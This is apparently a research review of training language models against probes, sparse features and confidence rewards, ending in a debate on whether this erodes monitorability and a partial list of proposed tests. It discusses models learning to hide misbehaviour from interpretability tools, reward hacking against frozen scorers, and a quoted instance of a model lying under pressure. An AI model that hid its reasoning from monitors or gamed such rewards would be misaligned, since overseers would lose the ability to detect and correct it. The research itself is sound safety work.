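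The probe gave each response a sycophancy score S, which Papadatos and Freedman subtracted from the reward R:

new reward = R − λ·S

The weight λ was set so that a response one standard deviation more sycophantic than average needed a reward about 0.75 standard deviations higher to make up for it.

They tested this by having a chat model write feedback on 300 poems after the user had said they liked the poem, said they disliked it, or given no opinion. GPT-4 then judged whether the feedback in the first two cases was more positive than the neutral feedback. The gap between how often this happened for liked poems and for disliked poems measured sycophancy, so an unsycophantic model would have a gap of about zero. The researchers then generated up to 32 responses and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of responses grew, the gap widened under the original reward and narrowed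 under the new one.

This shows that the probe's score was good enough to choose between responses from an unchanged model, but not that it would stay accurate if the model were trained against it. Papadatos and Freedman warn that probes can be brittle, and they left measuring any loss in general performance to later work.

### Preference pairs and penalties

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) changed the weights of Gemma-3-1B, a very small Google model, using a version without safety training. They had the model respond to toxic comments from online discussions, and a text classifier labelled each response as toxic or not. They fitted probes to the model's activations using those labels, then compared two ways of training the model on a probe's score.

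One approach used the probe to label preference data. The model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 prompts, and the researchers labelled the response with the lowest toxicity score as preferred and the one with the highest as rejected. They then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. As a baseline, they used the text classifier to choose the pairs instead.

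The other method added a frozen probe's score to the loss while the model learned to predict 10,000 toxic comments:

loss = text-prediction loss + λ·(probe's probability that the text is toxic)

This could help a developer who wants a model to learn from unfiltered web text without becoming more toxic. The table shows the results of both methods. The researchers fitted the held-out probes to the original model and never used them in training.

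| Training | Toxic responses | AUROC of held-out probes | AUROC of refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, pairs chosen by text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by one probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Text prediction, no penalty | 38% | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Text prediction, penalty from one probe | 35% | 0.947 | 0.973 |
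| Text prediction, penalty from ten probes | 35% | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Before training, 22% to 23% of responses were toxic. DPO with a probe therefore seems to have reduced toxicity, while the penalty at best slowed its increase. But each percentage comes from 100 prompts and a single training run, so the penalty's apparent benefit is a difference of three responses. The text classifier's lead over the probes also means little, because the same classifier graded the final responses.

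A stronger penalty didn't reliably help. With ten probes used in turn, toxicity was 37% at a penalty weight (λ) of 1, 36% at 10, 32% at 100 and 34% at 1,000. The two parts of the loss may have conflicted, because the text-prediction part trained the model to write toxic comments while the penalty trained its activations on those comments to score as harmless on the probes. Training can meet both objectives without making the model's own responses less toxic.

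More surprisingly, probes worked better after DPO on probe-chosen pairs than after DPO on classifier-chosen pairs. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning to prefer responses with low probe scores encourages the model to keep the features the probe uses. This is possible, but the probe scored all the responses before DPO began, and no gradient ran through it. Both versions of DPO trained only on pairs of texts, and differed only in which texts they paired. Repeating the runs would show whether the difference in probe performance is more than chance.

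The refitted probes in the top row give another reason for caution. They scored 0.770, while probes fitted before training scored 0.866. A loss of information can't explain the gap, because a refitted probe could have used the same direction as an old one. The refitted probes may have had too few toxic responses to learn from, since this model produced the fewest.

Using ten probes instead of one raised the held-out AUROC after DPO but not after training with the penalty. Refitted probes scored at least 0.926 in every run that had used a probe. Wehner and Fritz conclude that a developer who can refit afterwards has little need for many probes. That seems right for monitoring a finished model, but refitting only at the end doesn't correct the training signal, which may have become inaccurate during training.

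### A training loop that updates the probe

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* refits the probe during training. Each round has five steps:

1. Give the model harmful and ordinary prompts, and have it write a response to each.
2. Read the activation at every token of the responses and score it with the probe.
3. Penalise every token whose score isn't below the threshold by at least a set margin.
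4. Add a penalty for changes in the model's predictions on ordinary conversations, then update the model's weights.
5. Run labelled examples through the changed model, fit the probe to the new activations and start again.

The loss in steps 3 and 4 has this form:

loss = mean over tokens of max(0, m + z) + β·KL

Here z is the probe's score for a token, with the threshold at 0, and m is the margin. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's, and β sets its weight. With a margin of 1, a token that scores 2 adds 3 to the sum, one that scores −0.4 adds 0.6, and one that scores −1.5 adds nothing. Training therefore stops lowering the scores of tokens that the probe already classifies as clearly harmless. A loss that keeps lowering them gave very similar results.

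The loss changes how the model processes text it has just written, which changes its later responses. The loss does not specify what the model should write instead.

Step 5 also avoids the problem of labels going out of date as the model's behaviour changes. The harmfulness probe is trained on a public dataset of answers already labelled safe or unsafe, and those labels stay correct however the model changes. But the probe is trained on text written by people and other models, and it has to score the trained model's own text, which may come to look quite different.

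For harmfulness, the researchers used LoRA to train Mistral-7B and a version of Llama 3 8B with its ability to refuse removed. Training ran for up to 50 steps of 16 prompts each, or 800 responses in total. They compared a linear probe with a more flexible detector, a "polytope" of 16 linear boundaries that classifies a token as harmless only if it is on the safe side of all of them. The non-linear form of the polytope first transforms the activations with a small network.

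### Frozen probes against updated ones

With frozen probes, the probe's part of the loss fell to zero, but the models still helped with harmful requests. Their harmfulness score stayed above 0.40 on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 such requests. The score uses StrongREJECT, in which a language model rates how much usable help a response gives, from 0 to 1. With continuously updated probes, both the loss and the harmfulness score fell.

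The table gives scores on ClearHarm, a separate set of 40 harmful requests. For each probe run, the researchers chose the checkpoint with the lowest JailbreakBench score from those that kept at least 95% of the model's original performance on three ability tests. They did not use ClearHarm to choose checkpoints, which makes the scores in the table more trustworthy.

| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama 3 8B, refusals removed |
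|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Linear probe, frozen | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Linear probe, continuously updated | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Linear probe, fitted from scratch after each update | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Non-linear polytope, frozen | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Non-linear polytope, continuously updated | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Non-linear polytope, fitted from scratch after each update | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| DPO on 5,000 preference pairs | 0.11 | 0.59 |

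Every refitted detector did far better than every frozen one, but the differences among the refitted detectors are less reliable. The paper reports that the polytope is a better training signal than the updated linear probe. However, when the researchers rescored the Llama model trained with that probe on the same 40 requests for another experiment, it got 0.35 instead of 0.22. A gap that large between two scorings of the same model could account for much of the polytope's lead. In an appendix that compares four detectors, their trade-offs between safety and ability mostly overlap.

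By the end of training, the updated linear probes had turned by as much as 90 degrees from their original direction. The angle alone doesn't show how far the activations had moved, because probes fitted to different samples from one unchanged model can also differ widely. Wehner and Fritz fitted ten such probes, which had an average cosine similarity of 0.25, or an angle of about 76 degrees. The failure of the frozen probes is better evidence that training had made the original direction useless as a target.

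DPO is a fair baseline for probe training because it trains on outputs and needs no probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* gave every method the same data on Mistral, and probe training did better than DPO with 500 to 1,000 pairs and about as well with 5,000. On Llama without refusals, DPO barely reduced harmfulness on direct requests. Training on internals may therefore help most when labelled data are scarce or the model has no refusals left to reinforce. The paper also cites other experiments in which the outcome depended on detector quality, the training algorithm and regularisation strength (here, the KL term), so updating the probe may not be enough in every set-up.

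### What the models write instead

At the selected checkpoints with continuously updated probes, at most 1% of the trained models' responses to harmful requests were explicit refusals. Some responses offered something harmless instead without declining, such as a dessert recipe in reply to a request about a bomb. Others promised the harmful content but left it out. Many were disrupted text, especially those from Mistral. One Llama model, asked for a strategy for posting fake customer reviews, said it had one and then counted from 1 to 61. Another, asked how to make counterfeit money, wrote about the beauty of nature.

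StrongREJECT measures how much usable help a reply gives, so it counts nonsense as a success. That is acceptable if the only aim is to withhold instructions, but someone in distress who asks a dangerous question needs a coherent reply.

The damage doesn't seem to extend to ordinary tasks. With the updated linear probe, Mistral's accuracy went from 56% to 53% on general knowledge and from 39% to 43% on school maths, but its score for following instructions fell from 45% to 39%. Each test had only 100 to 285 questions, so changes of a few points may be due to chance. The models also refused at most 6% of 250 safe questions that sound alarming. But this test only counts refusals, so models that hardly ever refuse harmful requests would probably pass it even if they answered some safe questions with nonsense.

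The paper attributes the odd responses to the loss, which penalises bad activations without specifying a good answer. It suggests combining probe training with safety training on outputs. The safety training would teach the model to refuse, and the probe training would only have to make the harmful answer less likely.

Combining them might also give more lasting protection. Each method resisted some interventions and failed under others, as these scores for Llama 3 8B show:

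| Intervention | Original Llama with ordinary safety training | Refusals removed, then trained with updated polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the answer with a compliant opening | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Removing refusal directions | 0.09 to 0.76 | 0.13 to 0.17 |
| Fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations | 0.11 to 0.12 | 0.09 to 0.83 |

The starting scores differ between rows partly because the researchers graded the experiments separately. The second row is less impressive than it looks, because removing the directions that produce refusals can't do much to a model that doesn't rely on refusals.

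The last row shows a serious weakness of probe training. Fine-tuning for 75 steps on ordinary conversations, with no harmful examples, undid nearly all of its effect. The same happened to the other three probe-trained Llama models in the test. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that further training overrides the small set of LoRA weights that holds the new behaviour. Whatever the cause, an effect this easily undone is hard to describe as a deep change in what the model represents. Developers who train against a probe would need to do so last, or repeat it after each later update.

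### Honesty under pressure

The honesty experiment had better results. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, for 30 steps with probes at 16 of its layers. Both the probes and the training prompts came from a dataset in which the model is told to deceive. They then tested it on 100 items from MASK, a benchmark in which a model states what it believes and then answers under pressure to say something else. An answer counts as honest if it doesn't contradict the stated belief.

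The original model was honest in 47% of cases. Training raised this to 63% with a continuously updated linear probe, 70% with the non-linear polytope, and 75% with a polytope of ordinary linear boundaries. Performance on other tasks stayed close to the original, and the responses were coherent. One reason may be that the model already had an honest answer available, whereas the Llama model without refusals had no such alternative. In all three examples the paper prints, the original model gave the true answer when asked plainly, so training only had to make it do the same under pressure.

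With 100 items, each percentage has a standard error of about 5 points, so the order of the three detectors is uncertain. The honesty gains are probably also somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the checkpoint with the highest MASK score and then reported that score, and the best of 24 to 30 noisy results tends to be high partly by chance. They avoided this problem for harmfulness by choosing checkpoints on one set of requests and testing them on another.

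Still, the improvement on MASK is larger than earlier results would suggest, because lie probes transfer badly between kinds of lie. This may be partly because the training prompts and the test ask for similar things. In two of the three printed examples, the pressure comes from an instruction to write something false: an article proving that Tyrannosaurus rex never existed and a social media post proving that the Earth is flat. The trained models defended the fossil evidence and mocked the flat-Earth arguments. Both responses count as gains in honesty on MASK, but they could also mean that the model had become less willing to write persuasive text on request, which would be a drawback for someone like a teacher preparing a lesson on misinformation.

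In the remaining example, the model plays a public relations assistant for the Church of Scientology and has to say, in one word, whether the church's members have targeted its critics. The original model answered "No", contradicting its own belief, and the model trained with the linear probe answered "yes". The original answer is a lie by any definition, and training removed it. The category scores can't show how much of the overall gain comes from cases like this, because some categories have only a handful of items. In the disinformation category, honesty rose from 17% to 50% with the linear probe, but only to 33% with the non-linear polytope, which did better overall.

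### Whether fresh probes can still detect the property

Training against a probe could make a model harder to monitor even if it improved the model's behaviour. To check, the researchers fitted new linear probes to the selected checkpoints and tested them on held-out examples. The new probes had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 in the original models, and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, compared with 0.99. The scores stayed in these ranges even after training against the non-linear polytope, which might have left the property readable only by a non-linear detector. The researchers concluded that training against interpretability tools did not undermine later monitoring in this setting.

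A developer can't tell from a fresh probe's AUROC alone whether training worked. In the frozen runs, fresh probes also scored between 0.85 and 0.90 for harmfulness, although the models still complied with most of the requests they had complied with before. Training had lowered the scores of harmful and harmless text together, much as an ordinary update can, so the old threshold failed but the ranking held.

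A small drop in AUROC can also mean a larger drop in the share of harmful text a monitor catches. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless text are normally distributed with the same spread, and the monitor is allowed to flag 1% of harmless text. It would catch about 25% of harmful text at an AUROC of 0.88, the figure for the original Mistral model, and about 19% at 0.85, the figure after training against the polytope. The study doesn't report detection rates at a fixed false-positive rate, so the real loss could be smaller or larger.

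The main test also used held-out examples from the same source as the probes' training data. This matters most for dishonesty, where a high score on one kind of lie is weak evidence of a high score on others. An appendix extends the test to other datasets, but it offers only limited evidence about MASK, the dataset on which the researchers measured honesty. Probes reached an AUROC of only 0.73 on MASK even in the original model, so training had less detection ability to remove.

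The test texts came from datasets or from the original model, so the results show that the trained models still represent harmful text differently from harmless text when they read it, but not whether they do so when they write it. It is therefore unclear whether a probe could catch the trained model's own misconduct. The dessert recipe is ambiguous evidence. A fresh probe rated it as harmless overall but gave its highest scores to the word "bomb", which the paper takes as a sign that the harmful concept is still detectable. The probe could equally have been reacting to an alarming word, as the harmfulness probes in *False Sense of Security* did.

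To find out, researchers would have to collect responses from the trained model, label the harmful and dishonest ones that remain, and test the probes on those. Successful training leaves few such responses, so a fair test may need thousands of prompts to find enough.

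## Internal scores used as rewards in reinforcement learning

When a probe's score is part of the loss, the gradient shows training how to change each activation to improve that score. Reinforcement learning uses the score only as a reward, to decide which of several responses to the same prompt should become more likely. In its simplest form, the change to the weights is proportional to

Σ (rᵢ − r̄) · ∇ log p(responseᵢ)

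where rᵢ is the reward for response i, r̄ the average reward in the group, and p(responseᵢ) the probability of the model writing that response. If four responses get rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the average is 0.5. Training then pushes the model towards the first response and away from the last two, while the second has no effect. The gradient runs only through the probabilities of the words, so a person who handed out the same four rewards would produce the same update. The model's activations still change, but only as a by-product of changing what it writes.

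### Probes that find and grade unsupported claims

Prasad and colleagues used this approach to make Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, state fewer falsehoods as fact (hallucinations). Checking each claim during training would be expensive because it requires a person or a model with web search. They therefore checked a set of claims once and trained probes on the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out nearly 5 million checkable claims in about 77,000 of Gemma's answers and searched the web for evidence. It labelled 23% of the claims as unsupported.

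The training uses four probes:

1. Gemma writes a long answer to a factual question, and the first probe marks where each claim begins and ends.
2. The second probe estimates the probability that each claim is unsupported. Claims that score at least 0.7 go on to the next step.
3. A separate prompt says that a grader has questioned the claim, and Gemma writes 32 replies. Each reply maintains, retracts or corrects the claim.
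4. The third probe estimates the probability that a correction is right, and the fourth does the same for retractions. These probabilities become the rewards.
5. Training makes the better-scoring replies more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference version of the model.

Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so the researchers capped the reward for a retraction at 0.65 and adjusted the rewards to target 60 corrections for every 40 retractions. The original Gemma also judged the text of the replies, and vague replies received no reward.

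These rewards need good calibration as well as good ranking, because corrections and retractions are compared in the same group but scored by different probes. A probe is well calibrated if about 70% of the claims it scores at 0.7 are unsupported. Prasad and colleagues report that their probes were well calibrated on held-out examples, where the second probe had an AUROC of 0.94. After training, 85% of the claims the second probe flagged were unsupported, which is consistent with a threshold of 0.7, but it flagged only 56% of all unsupported claims.

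### What the 58% reduction includes

The headline 58% reduction in hallucinations was measured with the trained model and the probes working together. The probes keep checking the model's answers after training, and the model's corrections and retractions go into the text as it writes. The table compares several set-ups with the original model alone. The 31% and 57% are calculated from the paper's detailed results.

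| Set-up | Reduction in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Trained model alone | 10% |
| Original model with probes | 31% |
| Model fine-tuned on the reward probes' data, with probes | 39% |
| Trained model with probes, one reply per claim | 57% |
| Trained model with probes, best of 32 replies | 58% |

Reinforcement learning therefore added about 26 percentage points to what the probes achieved with the original model. On its own, the trained model made 15.8 unsupported claims per answer, down from 17.5. It still made about 63 claims in total, so the improvement didn't come from making fewer claims. The largest part of the 58%, 35 points, came from Gemma making fewer unsupported claims in the rest of an answer after correcting itself in an inserted reply. All these figures rely on Gemini, which also labelled the probes' training data, so any systematic mistakes it makes could affect both the probes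 and the figures. The researchers audited some of its labels by hand.

Training also had the side effect that the model almost never stood by a true claim the probes had flagged by mistake, whereas the original Gemma did so in 29% to 44% of these cases. This happened because a reply that maintained a claim earned no reward, even if the claim was true. The harm was small here, with about one false alarm per answer against more than five correct ones, and the 58% figure already includes it. But a model trained this way may give in whenever somebody questions it.

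Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search, or about 90 times as much. In a shorter account of the work, Prasad and colleagues put the cost of all 360 steps at about $2,500, so the exact saving is uncertain. The 90-fold figure also excludes the cost of the labels used to train the probes.

Gemma itself would be a cheaper judge. The researchers had the original model write 256 replies to each flagged claim, then chose one using either the probes or Gemma's own ratings. Choosing with the probes resolved 34% of the unsupported claims, choosing with Gemma's ratings resolved 22%, and a single reply resolved 17%. In an earlier version of the experiment, training on Gemma's ratings made the model hallucinate more. Gemma's activations seem to contain information missing from its ratings, but the probes may also have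 done better because they were trained on hundreds of thousands of graded replies, while Gemma rated replies without that training.

### A frozen copy reads the text

During training, the probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the trained model's text. This avoids drift, but it also makes the score depend only on the text. Suppose two models both write that a treaty was signed in 1848, but one internally represents the date as correct and the other as wrong. Both models get the same reward because the frozen copy processes the same text in each case.

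This hardly matters for hallucinations, since the truth of a claim doesn't depend on who makes it, but it matters a great deal for deception, because whether a false claim is a lie or an honest mistake depends on the internal state of the model that wrote it.

A probe on a frozen copy is close to an ordinary reward model, which is usually a language model with a small added layer that outputs a score. The main difference is that developers usually train the whole reward model but here train only the probe. The remaining case for using internals is therefore mostly efficiency. Prasad and colleagues argue that the original model already represents the relevant properties, so a simple probe can learn to grade replies from fewer labels and has less capacity to learn the wrong rule. That is plausible, but their correction probe still needed about 489,000 graded replies. A good test would be to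 train an ordinary reward model on the same labels and compare the accuracy and compute use of the two.

Prasad and colleagues, who work at the interpretability company Goodfire, argue that because no gradient reaches the probes, the model learns to write text that scores well instead of learning to change its activations to fool the probes. If so, the probes should still work on the trained model's own activations, and developers could use them to learn about the model that wrote the text.

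They tested this by using the reward probes to choose the best of 32 replies from the trained model. The chosen replies resolved 55.3% of unsupported claims when the probes read the trained model's activations and 55.5% when they read the frozen copy's. However, a single reply from the trained model succeeded 52% of the time, so choosing at random would have come within a few points of both results, and the test could hardly have detected a decline in the probes' performance.

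The detection probes provide better evidence of stability. Applied to each model's own activations, they detected 62% of unsupported claims in the original model's answers and 61% in the trained model's. But these probes were used only to select claims to question, not to set the reward, so the result doesn't show that a probe would keep working if its scores were the training target.

Goodfire has since announced that it reproduced the method on Silico, its commercial platform. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* describes Silico as a workspace for training and debugging models, with an agent that plans and runs experiments. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* lists the price as $1,000 a month. The reproduction is weak independent evidence because Goodfire developed the method and sells the platform. Testing the method on another behaviour, such as sycophancy,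 which Prasad and colleagues suggest as a next step, would show more about how widely it works.

### A reward model built from sparse features

In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) also read a frozen model, but they used features from a sparse autoencoder. They ran preferred and rejected responses through Gemma-2-9B and counted how often each feature was active in each group. They kept the 128 features that most favoured preferred responses and the 128 that most favoured rejected ones. They then scored each new response along the direction of each feature in activation space, and a small network combined the 256 scores into one. Only this network needs training. It has 0.13 million parameters, while the reward models they compared it with train 39 to 108 million.

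On a safety dataset, the reward model picked the preferred response in 94.4% of pairs. With random directions instead of the chosen ones, its accuracy was 93.0%, so most of its accuracy didn't depend on finding the right features. A version that used the whole activation reached 94.7%.

Liu and colleagues used the score to discard doubtful preference pairs before training with DPO, not as a reward in reinforcement learning. The resulting model gave the preferred response a higher probability in 79.9% of test pairs, compared with 78.7% when the filter used whole activations and 78.1% with no filter. Liu and colleagues attribute the advantage over whole activations to sparse features staying more reliable on text the model generates itself. However, the test had 1,000 pairs and they reported the best of five rounds, so a gap of about one point may be due to chance. The test also measured the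 probabilities of given responses, not what the model would write.

Sparse features can also supply rewards for individual tokens. The forum post *mechanistic interpretability as reward signal for rl* reports that such rewards, combined with a reward for correct answers, raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B on school maths from 64% to 83%. Accuracy reached 76% when the same features were used to score whole responses. Training brought no improvement for the first 232 steps, until the learning rate was increased, so the result also depended on the training settings.

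### Confidence as the reward

Some researchers reward the model's confidence in its own output, which requires neither a probe nor labels. One option is to reward low entropy. Another is self-certainty, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from treating every token as equally likely. For a vocabulary of V tokens with probabilities pⱼ, self-certainty at one position is

−(1/V) Σ log(V·pⱼ)

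and a response's score is the average over its tokens. Both measures rise or fall with confidence, but they behave differently as the model approaches certainty, as this example with only two possible tokens shows:

| Probabilities | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.69 | 0 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.06 | 1.61 |

Entropy cannot fall below zero, so a model that already gives one token 99% probability can gain little more reward by reducing entropy. But self-certainty has no upper limit, so the model can keep increasing its reward by making unlikely tokens even less likely.

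In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 maths problems with self-certainty as the only reward. For each problem, the model wrote seven solutions, and training favoured those it was more confident in. For comparison, the researchers trained the same model with rewards for correct answers.

| Training | School maths | Competition maths | Writing code | Predicting code output |
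|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Reward for correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Reward for self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Rewarding confidence worked nearly as well as rewarding correct answers on maths, and better on code. Some of this improvement probably came from the models learning to give answers in a usable form. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had mostly produced repetitive nonsense in the chat format, rose from 0.2% to 71.1% on school maths.

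The maths gains came almost entirely early in training. After ten steps of training on self-certainty, the 3B model scored 81.1% on school maths and 61.8% on competition maths, slightly above its final results. When trained instead on rewards for correct answers, it scored 75.8% and 59.6% after ten steps and kept improving.

Zhao and colleagues also tried scoring confidence with a frozen copy of the original model. Around step 100, the trained model began adding an already solved problem to its answers, which raised its score. Responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed. When the current model scored its own responses, training stayed stable. Freezing the scoring model therefore keeps the score consistent but doesn't stop the trained model from finding text that scores well for the wrong reason. Prasad and colleagues guarded against this with extra checks on each response's length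 and content.

Scoring with the current model removes that fixed target, but the model can then raise its score by becoming more certain of the same answer. Using self-certainty directly as a loss, which gives a gradient towards greater certainty, also led to collapse.

### Why the gains reverse

*No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the benefits of confidence rewards can be short-lived. The study tested self-certainty, low entropy and the average log-probability of the response as rewards on several small Qwen models. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 training steps and then declined, sometimes below its starting point. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B on 500 competition maths problems.

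| Training steps | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

(The paper gives the last total as 235, but its own breakdown adds up to 261, and 235 is the number of wrong answers.)

By step 20, the model was solving no more problems than before, but its score would have risen by 28 problems under a grader that accepted only correctly formatted answers. By step 40, it was solving 30 fewer problems than before.

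Rewarding a model's confidence can raise its accuracy at first. Suppose a model answers ten questions many times and gives its most common answer to each 70% of the time. That answer is right on eight questions. On the other two, the remaining 30% of answers are right. The model's expected accuracy is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%. If training makes it always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 80%. Accuracy can't go higher this way, because the reward also reinforces the two wrong answers.

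Once the model nearly always gives the same answer to a question, differences in confidence between its responses mostly come from things like wording or how much it checks its work. The training algorithm in both studies divides each response's advantage over the group average by the group's standard deviation, so tiny differences can strongly affect training. This may help explain why accuracy falls instead of levelling off.

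Zhang and colleagues propose a related explanation. Models tend to be uncertain at words such as "but" and "wait", where they reconsider a step, so rewarding confidence discourages these words. Qwen2.5-3B used them less than half as often after 40 training steps. At first, less hesitation helps the model finish within the length limit, but later it settles on wrong answers too early. The evidence is only correlational, because nobody restored the words to see whether accuracy recovered.

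A model's starting confidence also matters. Zhang and colleagues averaged the weights of a base model and its chat version in different proportions, then trained each mixture on self-certainty. The base model and mixtures with an initial entropy of at least 0.489 improved clearly, while the chat model and a mixture at 0.436 improved little or not at all. Chat training changes much more than entropy, so this doesn't prove that entropy is the cause. Qwen2.5-Math, which had already trained on a large amount of maths, kept improving throughout. That fits the example above, because a model whose most likely answers are more often right can gain more from giving them more consistently.

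Zhao and colleagues report that the model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones better after training on self-certainty than after training on correct answers. But this test used one response to each of many problems, so confidence could do well just by being higher on easy problems. The reward compares several responses to the same problem, and confidence could stop separating the right ones from the wrong ones while still being higher on easy problems. Developers need problems with known answers to notice this, even though the reward doesn't use any.

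## What should be shown before a signal becomes a training target

In March 2025, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called training a model with interpretability techniques "the most forbidden technique". *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes his argument that developers should train only on a model's final output, because they use interpretability tools to detect misbehaviour. He warned that if they train on what a tool reports, the model learns to hide its thinking from that tool, and they stop seeing misbehaviour where they most need to see it.

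Byrnes agrees about language models, unless interpretability becomes good enough to catch every bad thought. He makes an exception for systems in which the reward doesn't directly change the part that the tool reads. He thinks the human brain works this way. Believing that a friend is suffering feels bad, but the bad feeling doesn't directly rewrite the belief. Training a language model on a probe's score has no such separation. Byrnes later added that separation isn't complete protection, since a deceptive plan that the tool misses would still earn reward and become more common.

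### The case for trying it

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defends research on training on model internals in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, though he doesn't claim that developers should use the method on their largest models. He argues that all training pushes a model towards some imperfect measure of what developers want, and he sees no reason in principle to allow this for outputs but forbid it for internals. Goodfire's *Intentional Design* goes further and argues for guiding training with feedback in ordinary language, which carries far more information than a single reward, though Goodfire also sells tools for this kind of work.

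According to Nanda, whether training against a probe can work depends on what else the model could learn. Gradient descent, which adjusts the model's weights, tends to find the easiest change. The probe has to be very hard to defeat if defeating it is the only way for the model to do well on the task. If the model could also do well by behaving as intended, the probe only has to be harder to defeat than good behaviour is to learn. This may be why training against probes gave better results for honesty than for harmfulness.

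*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) quotes a comment by Bronson Schoen that raises what seems to be the hardest objection to answer. Developers who train only on behaviour can still check the model's written reasoning, and then its activations. If they train on the activations and the bad readings disappear, the model may only have learned to keep them from showing, and the developers have nothing left to check. Schoen also thinks laboratories put the burden of proof on the wrong side, because they assume a useful method doesn't cause this problem until somebody shows that it does.

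Nanda replies that there are several ways to check a model's internals. If linear probes stop working, non-linear probes, activation oracles or probes for other concepts may still work. He also doubts that there is much to lose yet, since he doesn't trust any existing lie detector. Lie probes have failed on new kinds of lie, which supports this doubt. But his first point is a prediction about how different tools fail, and developers would have to test it for the tools they plan to rely on.

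How much a second tool helps depends on whether it misses the same cases as the first. Suppose training leaves 100 cases of misconduct that the probe used in training doesn't flag. A second probe that misses 30% of them finds 70, but one that tends to miss the same cases as the first might miss 95% and find only five. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* therefore recommends choosing varied measures of good behaviour, training on some and keeping the others for evaluation. In some of the experiments it cites, models learned to misbehave without being flagged, while in others, training against strong or varied detectors produced honest models.

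Nanda worries more about probes that developers refit during training than about frozen ones. Each refit finds the property again, and further training may then push the model towards activations that no simple probe can read. If the probe is frozen, he expects that a new one would probably work after training. The one set of experiments with both kinds of probe doesn't support his worry about refitting, since fresh probes still worked on familiar examples after training against refit ones. But those runs lasted at most 50 steps, and Nanda's worry is about continued training.

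### Selecting models instead of training them

A developer can also use a detector without training on it. MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, argues that this is much safer. Suppose 10% of a developer's training methods produce an aligned model, a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, and a small change to the weights can make a misaligned model pass. If the developer adds the test to the loss, nearly every model will pass, and the share of aligned models among them will stay at about 10%. If the developer trains without the test and discards the models that fail it, 9% of all models are aligned and pass, and another 9% are misaligned and pass, so half of the models that pass are aligned.

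A weaker test helps much less, as MacDermott accepts. If only 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass, aligned models make up only 2% of those that pass. Selection is also expensive, because only 18% of models pass in the original example, so the developer would have to train five or six on average to get one that passes.

With those numbers, training on the detector is the better choice only if it produces aligned models more than half of the time. MacDermott's example assumes that it doesn't. That assumption is fair for the frozen harmfulness probes, which the models learned to satisfy while still helping with harmful requests. It fits the updated probes less well, because the models' behaviour did change in that case.

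*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, points out that an ordinary training objective already contains many imperfect measures of alignment, so developers can't avoid training on some of them and have to decide which to hold back. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* proposes a stricter rule, under which developers would evaluate the model before any training on internals, trust the later version no more than the earlier one, and release both. Repeated rounds would select for misconduct that the tools can't see, because ordinary training keeps producing new misconduct and training on internals keeps removing the part they can see.

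Evaluating the earlier version protects the evaluation, but a developer would need separate evidence to show whether the later version behaves better.

In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended that, all else being equal, developers prefer not to train models to make their written reasoning "look nice". The recommendation doesn't cover internal activations, and it is unclear whether any laboratory has a policy on training against them.

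Developers can also accidentally train on something they meant to hold back. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes technical errors that exposed the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and other models to the training signal, including one that went unnoticed for a long time. A developer who keeps a probe out of training should therefore confirm from the training records that the probe's scores never entered the loss or the reward.

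### Seven tests

There seems to be no agreed standard for when a signal is good enough to train on. The tests below come from a few published proposals and from what the experiments imply. Tests marked "Inferred" follow from experimental results rather than from a proposal about training.

| Test | Failure it would catch | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The score beats classifiers that read only the text, and a probe on another model that reads the same text | The probe detects wording | Inferred; Jalal-Kamali used the second comparison to interpret a probe |
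| 2. The score separates good from bad conduct under many wordings | The direction belongs to one phrasing | Inferred from Noël's results |
| 3. Moving the activations along the probe's own weights changes the behaviour | Training lowers the score and leaves conduct alone | Inferred; Herrmann and Levinstein ask for something similar before calling a state a belief |
| 4. The developer measures error rates at the threshold again at every checkpoint | Drift leads to wrong penalties | Inferred; Shire and Kim use such a check for monitors after an update |
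| 5. Judges who can't see the score assess conduct throughout training | The score improves and conduct doesn't | Inferred |
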